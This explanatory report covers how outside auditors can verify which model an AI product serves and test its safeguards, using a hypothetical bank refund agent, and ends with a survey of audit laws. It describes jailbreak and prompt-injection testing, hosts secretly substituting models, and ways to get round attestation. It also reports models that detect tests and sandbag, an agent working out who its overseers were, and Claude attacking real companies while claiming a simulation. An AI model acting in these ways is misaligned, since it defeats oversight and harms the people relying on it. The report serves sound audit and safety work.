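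Because the test uses Anthropic's own service as the reference, it can show that AWS serves the same model as Anthropic, but not that either serves the model Anthropic described in its system card. If Anthropic changed the model in both places on the same day, the two would still match.

To detect such a change, the auditor has to compare the endpoint's current answers with its past ones. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats this as a test of whether the model's parameters are the same as on an earlier date. The auditor must have collected answers before the change, so the method doesn't help an auditor who arrives after an incident.

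Silent changes appear to be fairly common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks on 189 endpoints from 10 hosts over more than four months. Each check requested one token and recorded its log probability, which is the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. The checks found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with public weights, where users might expect the most stability. Two hosts replied that they could not share details, and one, Nebius AI, added that it makes changes regularly.

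Hourly monitoring of this kind costs about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the maximum mean discrepancy test, but it requires the host to return log probabilities. According to Cai and colleagues, neither Bedrock nor Anthropic did so in March 2025. An auditor of the bank's agent would therefore probably have to use a test that needs only text.

A text-only test of this kind would not separate Fable 5.1 from Mythos 5.1 either. The two models share weights, and a request to pick a colour would trigger none of Fable's classifiers, so both should give the same pattern of answers. Fable's fallback to Opus 4.8 is just as hard to measure. Miao and colleagues can estimate how often a declared fallback model answers, but only if every request has the same chance of being sent to it. Fable's fallback depends on the content of the request, so a test that used harmless questions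 would estimate the fallback's share at close to zero, however often real customers encountered it.

### Honest changes that look like substitution

A supplier may change its agent in ways that its contract allows. It might rewrite the instructions, switch off the model's extended reasoning to save money, or adjust the sampling settings. These changes alter the agent's answers even though the model's weights stay the same.

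*CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how badly this affects existing tests. The study used an honest coding service that ran Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, in nine legitimate configurations. With reasoning switched off, three of the six tests, including those of Gao and Zhu, rejected the service in every audit. The knowledge-boundary test rejected it in 67.5% of audits under another legitimate configuration.

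More data makes this problem worse. When the researchers compared their own measurements with the default configuration alone, using four batches of tasks instead of one raised the average share of honest services wrongly flagged from 23.7% to 37.0%. This is because more data makes the test better at detecting a real difference, which in this case is in the configuration.

An auditor could allow a wider margin before calling a service dishonest, but would then miss some substituted models. Three of the legitimate configurations differed more from the default than three altered versions of the weights did, so a margin wide enough to pass every legitimate configuration also passed all three altered versions. One of those versions had its refusals removed, which is probably the substitution a safety auditor would most want to catch.

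Lu and colleagues therefore make the permitted configurations part of the claim. The auditor runs the real model in each one, collects several kinds of evidence, and accepts the service only if a single configuration explains all of it. This requirement prevents a dishonest host from matching one configuration on one measure and a different configuration on the next. Across 18 experimental settings, the method kept false alarms within the intended 5%. It separated real models from substitutes with an average score above 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and it also detected the version without refusals.

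These are the inventors' own results, and they depend on a complete list of permitted configurations. An honest supplier may fail the test if the list omits a permitted configuration, while a list that is too broad makes a substitute model harder to detect. The bank's supplier would have to disclose its system prompt and settings to the auditor and report each change.

In the bank's case, an auditor who asks the agent to pick a colour may get a refusal, because the supplier has told it to discuss only the bank's products. The supplier could instead let the auditor send questions directly to the host through the supplier's account, without the supplier's instructions. This gives a much cleaner comparison, but it only shows what the host serves to that account, and the product might call another model.

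### Hardware attestation

Attestation checks the machine instead of the model's answers, and it needs the host's cooperation. The host runs the model in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor designed to block access by the rest of the machine and by the host's administrators. Nvidia offers this on its Hopper and Blackwell AI chips.

When the protected area starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and it changes completely if even one bit of the file changes. The loaded software can then compute a hash of the model's weights. An auditor sends the machine a random number, and the machine returns a statement containing the hashes and that number, signed with a key held inside the chip. The chip's manufacturer vouches for the key with a certificate, so the auditor doesn't have to trust the host.

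The auditor checks that the certificate is genuine and that the manufacturer has not withdrawn it. The random number must be the one the auditor just sent, since otherwise the host could replay an old statement. The hashes must match the expected ones, which somebody must have published. A developer could publish the hash of a closed model without revealing the weights, because nobody can reconstruct them from the hash. Checking the software is harder, since its hash is useful only if the auditor knows what the software does. Cai and colleagues conclude that the software that serves the model would have to be open source.

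If all this is in place, attestation is far more precise than any statistical test. Even 8-bit compression or the smallest amount of fine-tuning changes the hash. A silent update would fail the check until the developer published a new hash. An auditor who kept the signed statements would also have a dated record of versions.

The protection seems to slow the model only modestly. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a single Nvidia H100 chip with and without it. With 64 requests at once, the protection cut output from 971 tokens per second to 943, a drop of under 3%. With one request at a time, the drop was about 15%. The wait for the first token grew by 6 to 11 thousandths of a second, which the bank's customers would not notice. Frontier models run across many chips, though, and protecting the traffic between chips could cause a larger slowdown than this small test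 suggests.

With attestation, the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the host. The signing key also has to stay secret, even though the host has physical access to the machine. Researchers have extracted attestation keys from some Intel processors, and anyone who holds such a key can sign false statements about what a machine is running, so the auditor also has to check that the chip's firmware includes the manufacturer's latest fixes. Mistakes in the serving software are a separate risk, because a flawed program still has a valid hash.

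Adoption may be a bigger obstacle than any of these, as Cai and colleagues argued in 2025. A bank's auditor can run a statistical test on a host without asking anyone, but attestation requires the host to install the right hardware, the developer to publish hashes, and both to keep them up to date.

### Cryptographic proof of each answer

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the chip. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short string that ties the developer to one exact set of numbers without revealing them. For each request, the host proves that running those weights on the given input produces the given output. The verifier checks the proof mathematically against the commitment, the input and the output. Nobody has to sign the proof, because a false one would fail this check. In a zero-knowledge version, the proof reveals nothing else about the weights.

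The difficulty is the computing time needed to produce the proof. Gao and colleagues cited a 2022 system by Kang and colleagues that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition model. Methods have improved since then, but in 2025 Cai and colleagues still described the overhead for large language models as substantial. The bank's customer is waiting to hear about her refund, so a proof that takes minutes would have to come after the answer.

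A host might not need to prove every answer. It could commit to its computation for every request, and an auditor could later pick some requests at random and demand proofs only for those. If the host had used another model for 10% of requests, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them 99.5% of the time. The host must not know in advance which requests the auditor will pick. The host also has to fix the random numbers that the model uses to choose its words, or it could try different ones until it got an answer it liked.

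This would greatly reduce the cost, but the host must still be willing to take part. For this reason, Lu and colleagues rule out both attestation and proofs for ordinary customers. A bank supervisor or a large customer could perhaps insist on them.

### What proof of the weights leaves open

Neither attestation nor a cryptographic proof shows that a model is safe. A signed statement could distinguish Fable 5.1 from Mythos 5.1 only if it covered the classifiers and their settings as well as the weights. The supplier's instructions arrive with each request, so a measurement taken at machine startup does not include them. A hash can confirm that a classifier is present but can't show whether it works.

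Proof of the weights is still useful because it can connect a safety test to the model that customers use. An evaluator can record the hash of the weights it tested, and an auditor can check that the host's machine reports the same hash. This could work even when evaluators need to look inside a closed model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) proposes secure enclaves, which are the same kind of protected area, as one way to give evaluators this access while keeping the model confidential. The enclave used for the evaluation could report the hash, so an auditor could detect whether the developer had submitted one model for testing and sold another.

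The harder problem is that some traffic may never reach the attested machine. A host with a hundred machines could attest one and run a compressed model on the other 99. Encryption is a good way to address this. The protected area creates its own key pair and includes the public key in the signed statement. Users whose software encrypts requests with that key can be confident that only the attested machine will read them.

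In the bank's case, however, that software belongs to the supplier. It could pass the check while the auditor watched, then send later requests to a cheaper model elsewhere. The host would receive fewer requests but would have no reason to notice. To detect the switch, the auditor would have to read the supplier's code and compare the number of conversations in the bank's app with the number of requests at the host. That comparison works only if both logs are complete.

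The attested machine could also sign each answer, and the supplier could pass the signatures on to the bank. The bank could then spot any answer that lacked one. But each signature would cover the model's exact output and everything the model had received, including the supplier's instructions and the customer's recent transactions. The bank could verify a signature only if the supplier handed over all of that text, which many suppliers would regard as a trade secret.

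## What can an auditor learn by testing through the operator's product?

An auditor can open the bank's app, write to the agent as a customer would, and read the replies, even without the supplier's instructions or a signed statement from the host. This black-box test covers the whole product, with every company's controls in place.

### Designing the test

The auditor first needs a claim that a test could disprove. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) advises developers to turn each policy into a requirement. A rule against using the model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent such use. The developer should also name the attackers it has in mind and any assumptions it makes. An operator can do the same. The bank's supplier might claim that the agent never pays a refund above £250 without an employee's approval, and that it never helps a customer open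 an account in someone else's name.

The auditor then decides what counts as a failure, before seeing any results. For the refund limit, a failure is a payment above £250 in a test copy of the bank's system with no approval on record. The auditor ignores what the agent wrote, since it might have promised a refund that was never paid. The claim about accounts is harder to grade because a reply can begin with a refusal and then give useful instructions. The auditor needs a written rule, with examples, for how much help is too much.

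The test should include ordinary requests, such as past customers' messages with the personal details removed, and adversarial ones from testers trying to get past the control. It should also include requests the agent ought to fulfil, such as a £40 refund or a joint account with a spouse, because otherwise an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, ran such a test for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious purpose because many cyber tasks also have legitimate uses. It tested the requests as written and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model. Other AI models judged whether each reply complied fully.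 CAISI also used a separate scoring guide for each question to measure how much relevant detail the reply contained, because a jailbroken model may comply and still give a poor answer. The most effective jailbreak tended to reduce the detail in GLM-5.2's replies.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests, but it never refused on ten longer tasks that had it work step by step as an agent to exploit a software flaw. CAISI concluded that the safeguards don't fully prevent help with attacks when the request isn't openly malicious. CAISI and AISI reported a similar problem with another open-weight model, Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations during their tests. An auditor of the bank's agent should therefore test the agent's actions as well as its answers, because it might refuse to explain a fraud but still carry out the steps if a customer asks for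 them one at a time.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the auditor sends 3,000 forbidden requests and the agent handles all of them correctly. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because the auditor may have been lucky. If the agent fails on a share p of such requests and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

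p ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 trials, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The agent could therefore fail up to 1,000 times in a million similar requests. The real rate may be much lower, but this test can't show that it is.

The bound applies only to similar forbidden requests. If one customer message in 100 is such a request, a million messages contain 10,000 of them, and the bound allows up to 10 failures.

An auditor needs many trials to show that a failure rate is low. To show with 95% confidence that the bank's agent works around controls less than 0.01% of the time, as Anthropic reported for its internal use of Mythos 5.1, an auditor would need 30,000 trials without a failure. A model that refused all 30 requests in a test of CAISI's size could still comply with up to 9.5% of similar requests. Similarly, if each of CAISI's ten exploit tasks counts as one trial, a model that refused none of them could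 still refuse up to 26% of such tasks.

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, which is 0.16% for 3,000 trials. The auditor can't dismiss that failure as a fluke and start again, because anyone who repeats a test often enough will eventually get a run with no failures.

The trials may also not all be independent. If the auditor sends 300 different requests ten times each, and the agent always handles a given request the same way, the test has only 300 independent trials and the bound is 1%. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, notes in its guidance on outside assessments that small changes in a prompt can have surprising effects on a model, so varying the wording helps. Grading errors also raise the bound, to 0.125% if the grader misses one failure in five, because 3,000 trials are then worth only 2,400.

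### Attackers who adapt

An attacker chooses requests that work, so those requests aren't a random sample. Suppose one phrasing in ten million gets past the agent's controls. A random test of 3,000 phrasings has a 0.03% chance of including it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time and share it with others. The 3/n bound would be correct for ordinary requests, but it wouldn't help predict what this attacker could do.

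How testers ask can make a large difference. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), DeepSeek's most secure model at the time answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the US models tested. Even the 8% applies only to known techniques, and a new one might get more requests answered.

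CAISI used both known and new attacks to test whether an agent running GLM-5.2 could be hijacked by instructions hidden in an email or document it reads. It first tried 31 public attacks, choosing the best for each situation on one set of cases and measuring it on another, and none succeeded. It then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models but not for as long as the closed US models. Its resistance to the public attacks therefore did not guarantee that it would resist new ones.

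If attackers adapt, an auditor learns more by measuring how much work a successful attack takes. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. Testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, and focused on biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first model and more than seven hours for the second. AISI had nonetheless found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

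These times are hard to apply to other attackers. AISI expects a novice to need far longer, but a novice could get the jailbreak from an expert. Attack tools are also improving. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so times from 2025 may already be too long. AISI's *Principles* therefore recommend regular reassessment.

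A developer's strong result on biology is weak evidence that the bank's agent will resist fraudsters. AISI found that jailbreaks were often much easier to find outside biological misuse, because some safeguards cover only one kind of request. The auditor could give skilled testers a fixed number of hours to try to make the agent exceed the refund limit, then report the hours and the testers' experience alongside the failure rate from the fixed test set.

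### Where a refusal comes from

If the agent refuses to help a customer open an account in her neighbour's name, the refusal may come from the model's training, the developer's classifiers, the host's filter, or the supplier's instruction to discuss only the bank's products. The customer may see the same apology in every case.

The source of a refusal matters because it determines which company could remove it. If the refusal depends on one sentence in the supplier's instructions, the supplier could delete that sentence by accident the next time it rewrites the instructions. If the refusal comes from the model's training, it is more likely to survive the rewrite but could disappear when the developer releases a new version.

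The auditor can narrow down the source by sending the same requests to three places: the developer's own interface, the host's endpoint without the supplier's instructions, and the finished product.

| Developer's interface | Host's endpoint | Finished product | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | The model's training or the developer's classifiers are probably enough without the supplier's controls |
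| Answers | Refuses | Refuses | The host's filter blocks the request |
| Answers | Answers | Refuses | The supplier's instructions or software block it |
| Refuses | Answers | Answers | The developer's classifiers don't run at the host, or the host serves a different version |
| Refuses | Refuses | Answers | The supplier's instructions weaken the refusal, or the product uses another model |

The last pattern is the most worrying, because tests of the model alone would not have revealed the problem.

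The auditor has to compare results across the whole set of requests, because a single request proves little. Suppose the host's endpoint refuses eight requests that the developer's interface answered, and answers none that the interface refused. If the two behaved alike, each difference would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of all eight going the same way would be 2 × (½)⁸, or 0.8%, so the host probably adds a control. If six differences went one way and two the other, the chance of a split at least that uneven would be 29%, and the auditor couldn't draw a conclusion.

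The comparison also needs the same model version and settings in all three places, which identity tests would have to check. With fallback, a refusal could also come from Opus 4.8 when the auditor meant to test Fable 5.1.

Even a well-run comparison can't separate all the sources of the model's behavior. At the developer's interface, the auditor can't tell the effects of training from those of the classifiers unless the developer switches the classifiers off. In the product, the auditor also can't tell whether a behavior comes from the supplier's instructions or the supplier's filters. The supplier could help by letting the auditor run the instructions directly at the host's endpoint, without the rest of the supplier's software.

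Overlapping controls are harder to test. When controls in all three places refuse a request, the auditor doesn't know whether the supplier's controls would have worked without the model's refusal. The supplier's controls might never have worked, and nobody would notice until a new model answered the request. Controls can also depend on each other, so that a request gets through only under one combination of instructions and filters. The auditor would have to switch controls off one at a time and then in combination, which is possible only in a test copy and with several companies' help.

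The three-way comparison can't be used for the refund limit, because the developer's interface has no refund tool and no bank employee to approve refunds. The limit can only be tested through the product.

Published evaluations have the same attribution problem. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no added filters, but tested the US models' safeguards with their developers' system-level protections on. GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive biology questions. The comparison is fair for someone choosing between the products as they would be used, but it can't show how much of the difference came from the models' training. CAISI also warned that tests through Z.ai's interface or other hosts might give different results, especially for safeguards. A bank whose supplier rents GLM-5.2 from a host would need to test it again through that host.

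### How much access is enough?

Researchers disagree about how far an audit can rely on black-box tests. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than black-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), including Casper, restate much of the argument in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. A model accepts so many inputs that an evaluator can try only a tiny share, and the result depends heavily on which ones they choose. Black-box methods are particularly unreliable for finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only after a certain trigger. If the trigger is an unusual phrase, 3,000 ordinary requests will almost certainly miss it.

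*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least black-box access. An auditor who queries the system gets concrete evidence of how it behaves in practice, whatever its internal design. Such tests are easy to repeat and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. The paper does not settle when an auditor needs that deeper access.

These positions are compatible, since a minimum can be necessary without being sufficient. The practical disagreement is about which claims need deeper access. At the bank, the auditor needs to test the product to check the refund limit, and full access to the developer's weights would not help much. Checking that the model has no hidden trigger does require looking inside it.

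Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for evaluators who test dangerous capabilities. Each level combines access to the model with information about it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | What an evaluator can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send requests and read replies; can include the model's written reasoning, a version without refusal training, and classifiers switched off | Minimal, such as the system prompt and a list of safeguards | Find obvious weaknesses; separate some refusals from a lack of ability |
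| AL2 | Grey-box: also token probabilities, some internal activations, the classifiers' responses, and training on the evaluator's own data | Substantial, such as filter thresholds and error rates | Estimate rare behaviour with fewer samples; see which filter responded |
| AL3 | White-box: full activations and gradients, and direct tests of the classifiers | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports | Search for hidden behaviour and test each classifier separately |

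Gradients show how small changes inside the model would alter its output, so an evaluator can use them to search for weaknesses instead of guessing. The paper's black-box category allows more access than an ordinary customer has, because a customer can't switch classifiers off or use a version without refusal training.

Some of this access would help an auditor work out what caused a refusal. With the classifiers off, the auditor can see the effect of the model's training by itself. If the auditor can see the classifiers' responses, they don't have to guess from the refusal message which filter blocked a request. They can also check the system prompt for an instruction that could explain the refusal.

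Token probabilities can also reduce the amount of testing. If a model has a one in 100,000 chance of giving a particular short, forbidden reply, an evaluator who can see the probabilities can read that figure directly. An auditor who could only count replies would need about 300,000 trials without that reply to show that the rate was no higher. This works best for short, specific replies, because a harmful answer can be worded in too many ways to add up all their probabilities.

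Deeper access is riskier for the developer because an evaluator could leak a classifier's weaknesses or use token probabilities to work out details of the model's design. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers or bringing evaluators on site. Evaluators also need time to use the access. According to the paper, Apollo and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, which is enough time to run existing tests but rarely enough to design new ones.

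The three levels describe the access a developer can grant. In the bank's case, the supplier holds the system prompt and the refund permissions, so Anthropic could give an auditor AL3 access to the model and the auditor would still not learn about the £250 limit.

### Models that recognise a test

These results are less useful if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Evaluators particularly worry about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly to seem less capable. AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests and found no model reasoning openly about sandbagging. In a few cases, though, models noticed that they were being evaluated and acted differently. The monitor read only what the models wrote, so it could have missed models that recognised the test without mentioning it.

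Agents can learn a lot from their surroundings. In April 2026, AISI described running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on an isolated part of its research platform. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. More recently, according to a headline from The Decoder on the *AI safety* page of the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI, OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers. A headline is weak evidence, but it is consistent with what AISI had seen.

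Recognition also weakens the 3/n bound. If the bank's agent recognised 90% of the 3,000 test requests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 300 would be evidence about its normal behaviour. The bound would rise from 0.1% to 1%, and the auditor wouldn't know which 300 to count.

A test can make a model look more dangerous than it is in normal use, as well as safer. In Anthropic's cyber tests, for example, Claude attacked real companies while writing that it was in a simulation.

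The precautions that hide an identity test from a host also help here, but the transactions have to be plausible too. A test copy of the bank in which every customer is called "Test User" would reveal the test. The auditor could also send each request in two versions, one realistic and one that looks like a test. A difference in the results would suggest that recognising a test affects the agent's behaviour, but finding no difference would not prove that the agent had failed to recognise the realistic version as a test.

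Looking inside the model may help auditors detect sandbagging, but the evidence so far is mixed. AISI trained probes to detect it from models' internal activity. On small models, the probes worked well at every level of difficulty, while monitors that read only the outputs became less accurate on harder tasks. With a larger model and a more complex task, both methods became less accurate. AISI suggests that deliberate underperformance may be hard for monitors to distinguish from unintentional mistakes, which are more common on hard tasks.

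### The risk to the tester

An adversarial test looks like an attack, and a company's monitoring may flag it as one. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed the policies of seven leading developers and found that none fully protected independent testers. The developers' terms prohibited much of this research, so testers risked losing their accounts or facing legal action. Companies had sometimes suspended researchers who reported flaws. Some developers may have changed their terms since, so an auditor has to check the current ones.

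The institute's brief proposes a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to punish research done in good faith. Researchers who look for security flaws in ordinary software already have more protection, through companies' promises, established rules for reporting flaws, and legal safeguards from the US Department of Justice. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for similar protection for AI research.

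Public institutes can avoid much of this risk by testing with the developer's consent. AISI gets access to models before release under voluntary agreements (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, 2026). A private auditor hired by the bank may have no such agreement and no statutory right to test.

The bank risks losing the whole service, not just the auditor's account. Thousands of adversarial requests could make the supplier look like an abuser, and if the host suspended the supplier's account, real customers would be cut off. Testing through a separate account would protect them, but the host could then recognise the auditor, and that account might have different filters from the one customers use.

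The auditor could ask the supplier, host and developer for written permission to test through the normal account during a several-month period, without telling them the exact dates or requests. The companies would expect a test but find it harder to prepare for one. The host would still need a contact who could quickly confirm that a suspicious burst of traffic belonged to the auditor, and that person should not work on the controls under test.

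## What access do AI laws and agreements give an outside auditor?

An auditor who tests the bank's agent needs permission from the supplier, the host and the developer, any of whom can refuse. A legal right of access would be more reliable. In the United States, only Illinois requires developers to open their records to an outside auditor. The European Union gives a comparable power to a public authority, and several developers have promised access voluntarily.

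| Instrument | Who undergoes the audit | Against what standard | What the auditor may see | Who gets the report | Start | Hosts and operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | The Act's duties, including the developer's own safety framework | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Developer in full; state and public with redactions | 2028 | No |
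| California SB 813 | Companies that volunteer | Methods that the state considers when it approves the auditor | Whatever the company agrees to | Left to the parties | State criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Only if they volunteer |
| California AB 1405 | Companies that have their compliance with state law audited | The relevant state law | Whatever the company or another law allows | The audited company | 2029 | Yes, if state law applies to their controls |
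| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | None | Nothing | Nobody | Other duties start on 1 January 2027 | No |
| EU AI Act, model evaluations | Developers of general-purpose models | The Act, and systemic risks in the EU | The model, through an interface or other technical means, including source code | European Commission | August 2026 | No |
| EU code of practice | Developers that signed, for their riskiest models | Systemic risks | Access adequate for the evaluation | The Commission's AI Office, through the developer | August 2025 | No |
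| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | The company's internal controls | Whatever the company agrees to | Left to the company | Signed 29 September 2026 | Only those that signed |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Left to each agreement | Left to each agreement | Left to each agreement | Promised in September 2026 | No |

### Annual audits in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* became law in July 2026 as SB 315. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. The act applies to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These companies must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January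 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks. A framework is a published document that explains how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The Act lists ten subjects that the framework has to cover, such as how the developer protects unreleased weights, but the developer writes the commitments. A developer that promised to test its classifiers monthly and missed two tests could get a worse report than a competitor that promised only "regular" tests.

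The Act also covers only very large harms, far larger than a refund paid without approval. A catastrophic risk must involve the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

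Even the break-ins during Irregular's tests might not have counted as "critical safety incidents", which developers must report within 72 hours. To qualify, an incident must involve injury or death, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases such a risk. An auditor could still have asked whether each developer followed its own framework when preparing the tests.

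The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. The Act does not mention access to the model itself, so an auditor who wanted to run tests with the classifiers off would have to argue that model access counts as necessary material. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

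The right to materials is also less useful when another company holds them. Suppose Anthropic's framework promised that its classifiers would screen all Fable traffic. On the version of Foundry that Anthropic runs, the auditor could ask Anthropic for the classifiers' records. On Bedrock, AWS stores the traffic and Anthropic has no access to the accounts. The auditor could read Anthropic's contract with AWS and any reports from AWS, but could not demand AWS's logs. Amazon might qualify as a large frontier developer because of the models it trains, but an audit of Amazon would concern those models.

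The audit report must assess the developer's internal controls, including which of its employees and contractors are responsible for them. This could help in a case like Irregular's, because the auditor could ask who at Anthropic was supposed to confirm that the test network was closed. But the auditor would still need Irregular's permission to inspect the network.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The Act exempts unredacted reports held by the agency or attorney general from public-records requests, so its drafters evidently expected those offices to hold one sometimes.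 The state might obtain one through a lawsuit, or the developer might provide it voluntarily.

In Illinois, a developer may follow a federal law instead of the state's if the state agency finds the federal law's audit and reporting rules at least substantially equivalent. DLA Piper reports that independent audits are under consideration in a federal discussion draft, the "Great American AI Act".

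### California regulates the auditors

In September 2026, California enacted two laws about AI auditors, but neither requires a company to hire one.

*SB 813* (2026), as reproduced by GovBuddy, requires California's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations". Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider how applicants manage conflicts of interest and whether they are independent of the companies they assess. The organizations may charge those companies market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result.

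The framework is voluntary, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author. Under the law's explicit terms, nobody has to hire one of these organisations to develop, deploy or operate an AI system. The law does offer an incentive to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though it doesn't decide the case. This could appeal to the bank's supplier, which could have its whole agent assessed, including the refund limit, because the law covers AI systems as well as models. The supplier would still need the host and developer to cooperate on the parts it doesn't control.

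The second law, *AB 1405* (text from CalMatters, 2026), creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law. A private test of the refund limit would probably not require registration unless a state law made the limit necessary.

To keep auditors independent, the registry law bars them from assessing work that they designed or operated for the company. It also bars anyone from working on an audit if they held a job at the company in the previous 12 months with material responsibility for what is being audited. An earlier version of the bill would also have stopped auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final version stops individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, so an auditor could be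 tempted to please a future employer. Licensed accountants can meet the independence rules by following their own profession's standards.

The auditor gives its report to the audited company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. But the report must describe any part of the subject that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in evidence or access. This could be the most useful provision for a bank. If the supplier's auditor never saw the host's filter settings, the report would have to disclose that, and the bank could insist on reading it before signing a contract. The bank would learn much less from registration alone, since the state must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement.

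### New York dropped its audit requirement

Earlier drafts of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* required outside audits, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version does not. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on 27 March 2026. From 1 January 2027, large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, file disclosures and report safety incidents (Davis Polk, 2026).

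Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither New York nor California requires independent audits. New York creates a new office that can write rules for developers. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the office is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. The department therefore has staff who know how to examine firms, but the RAISE Act gives an outside auditor no right to see a developer's records.

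### The EU's power to evaluate models

The EU AI Act calls a model's developer its "provider" and calls a company that builds the model into a product a "downstream provider". In the bank's case, the supplier is the downstream provider, and the bank is a "deployer", a company that uses an AI system in its work.

Article 92 lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when the documents it has requested from the developer are not enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. It can demand access through the model's programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever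 is higher.

The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. They are stronger than an Illinois auditor's rights in that they explicitly cover access to the model. But the Commission chooses whether to start an evaluation, while Illinois requires an audit every year. A private auditor working for the bank can't use Article 92. And because the power applies to the model's developer, it would not give the Commission's experts the host's logs or the supplier's instructions.

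Article 53 gives the supplier a right of its own, because the developer must give companies that build products on its model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits. An annex lists the minimum, which includes the acceptable-use policy, the permitted inputs and outputs, and how to integrate the model, but not the results of the developer's safety tests. For models with systemic risk, the developer must describe those results in the technical file that the AI Office can request. The bank is only a deployer, so it would have to ask the supplier for the information the supplier had received. If the developer doesn't provide the required information, the supplier can complain to the AI Office.

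A supplier rarely becomes responsible for the model itself. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission said that a company that modifies a model normally becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the supplier would have to use more than 10²⁶, which is far beyond ordinary fine-tuning. Writing instructions, adding filters and connecting a refund tool involve no training, so they don't count towards the threshold.

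Responsibility for a high-risk system passes to another company much more easily. Under Article 25, a company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A refund agent is probably not high-risk, but if the bank started using it to decide who was creditworthy, the bank could become the provider of a high-risk system.

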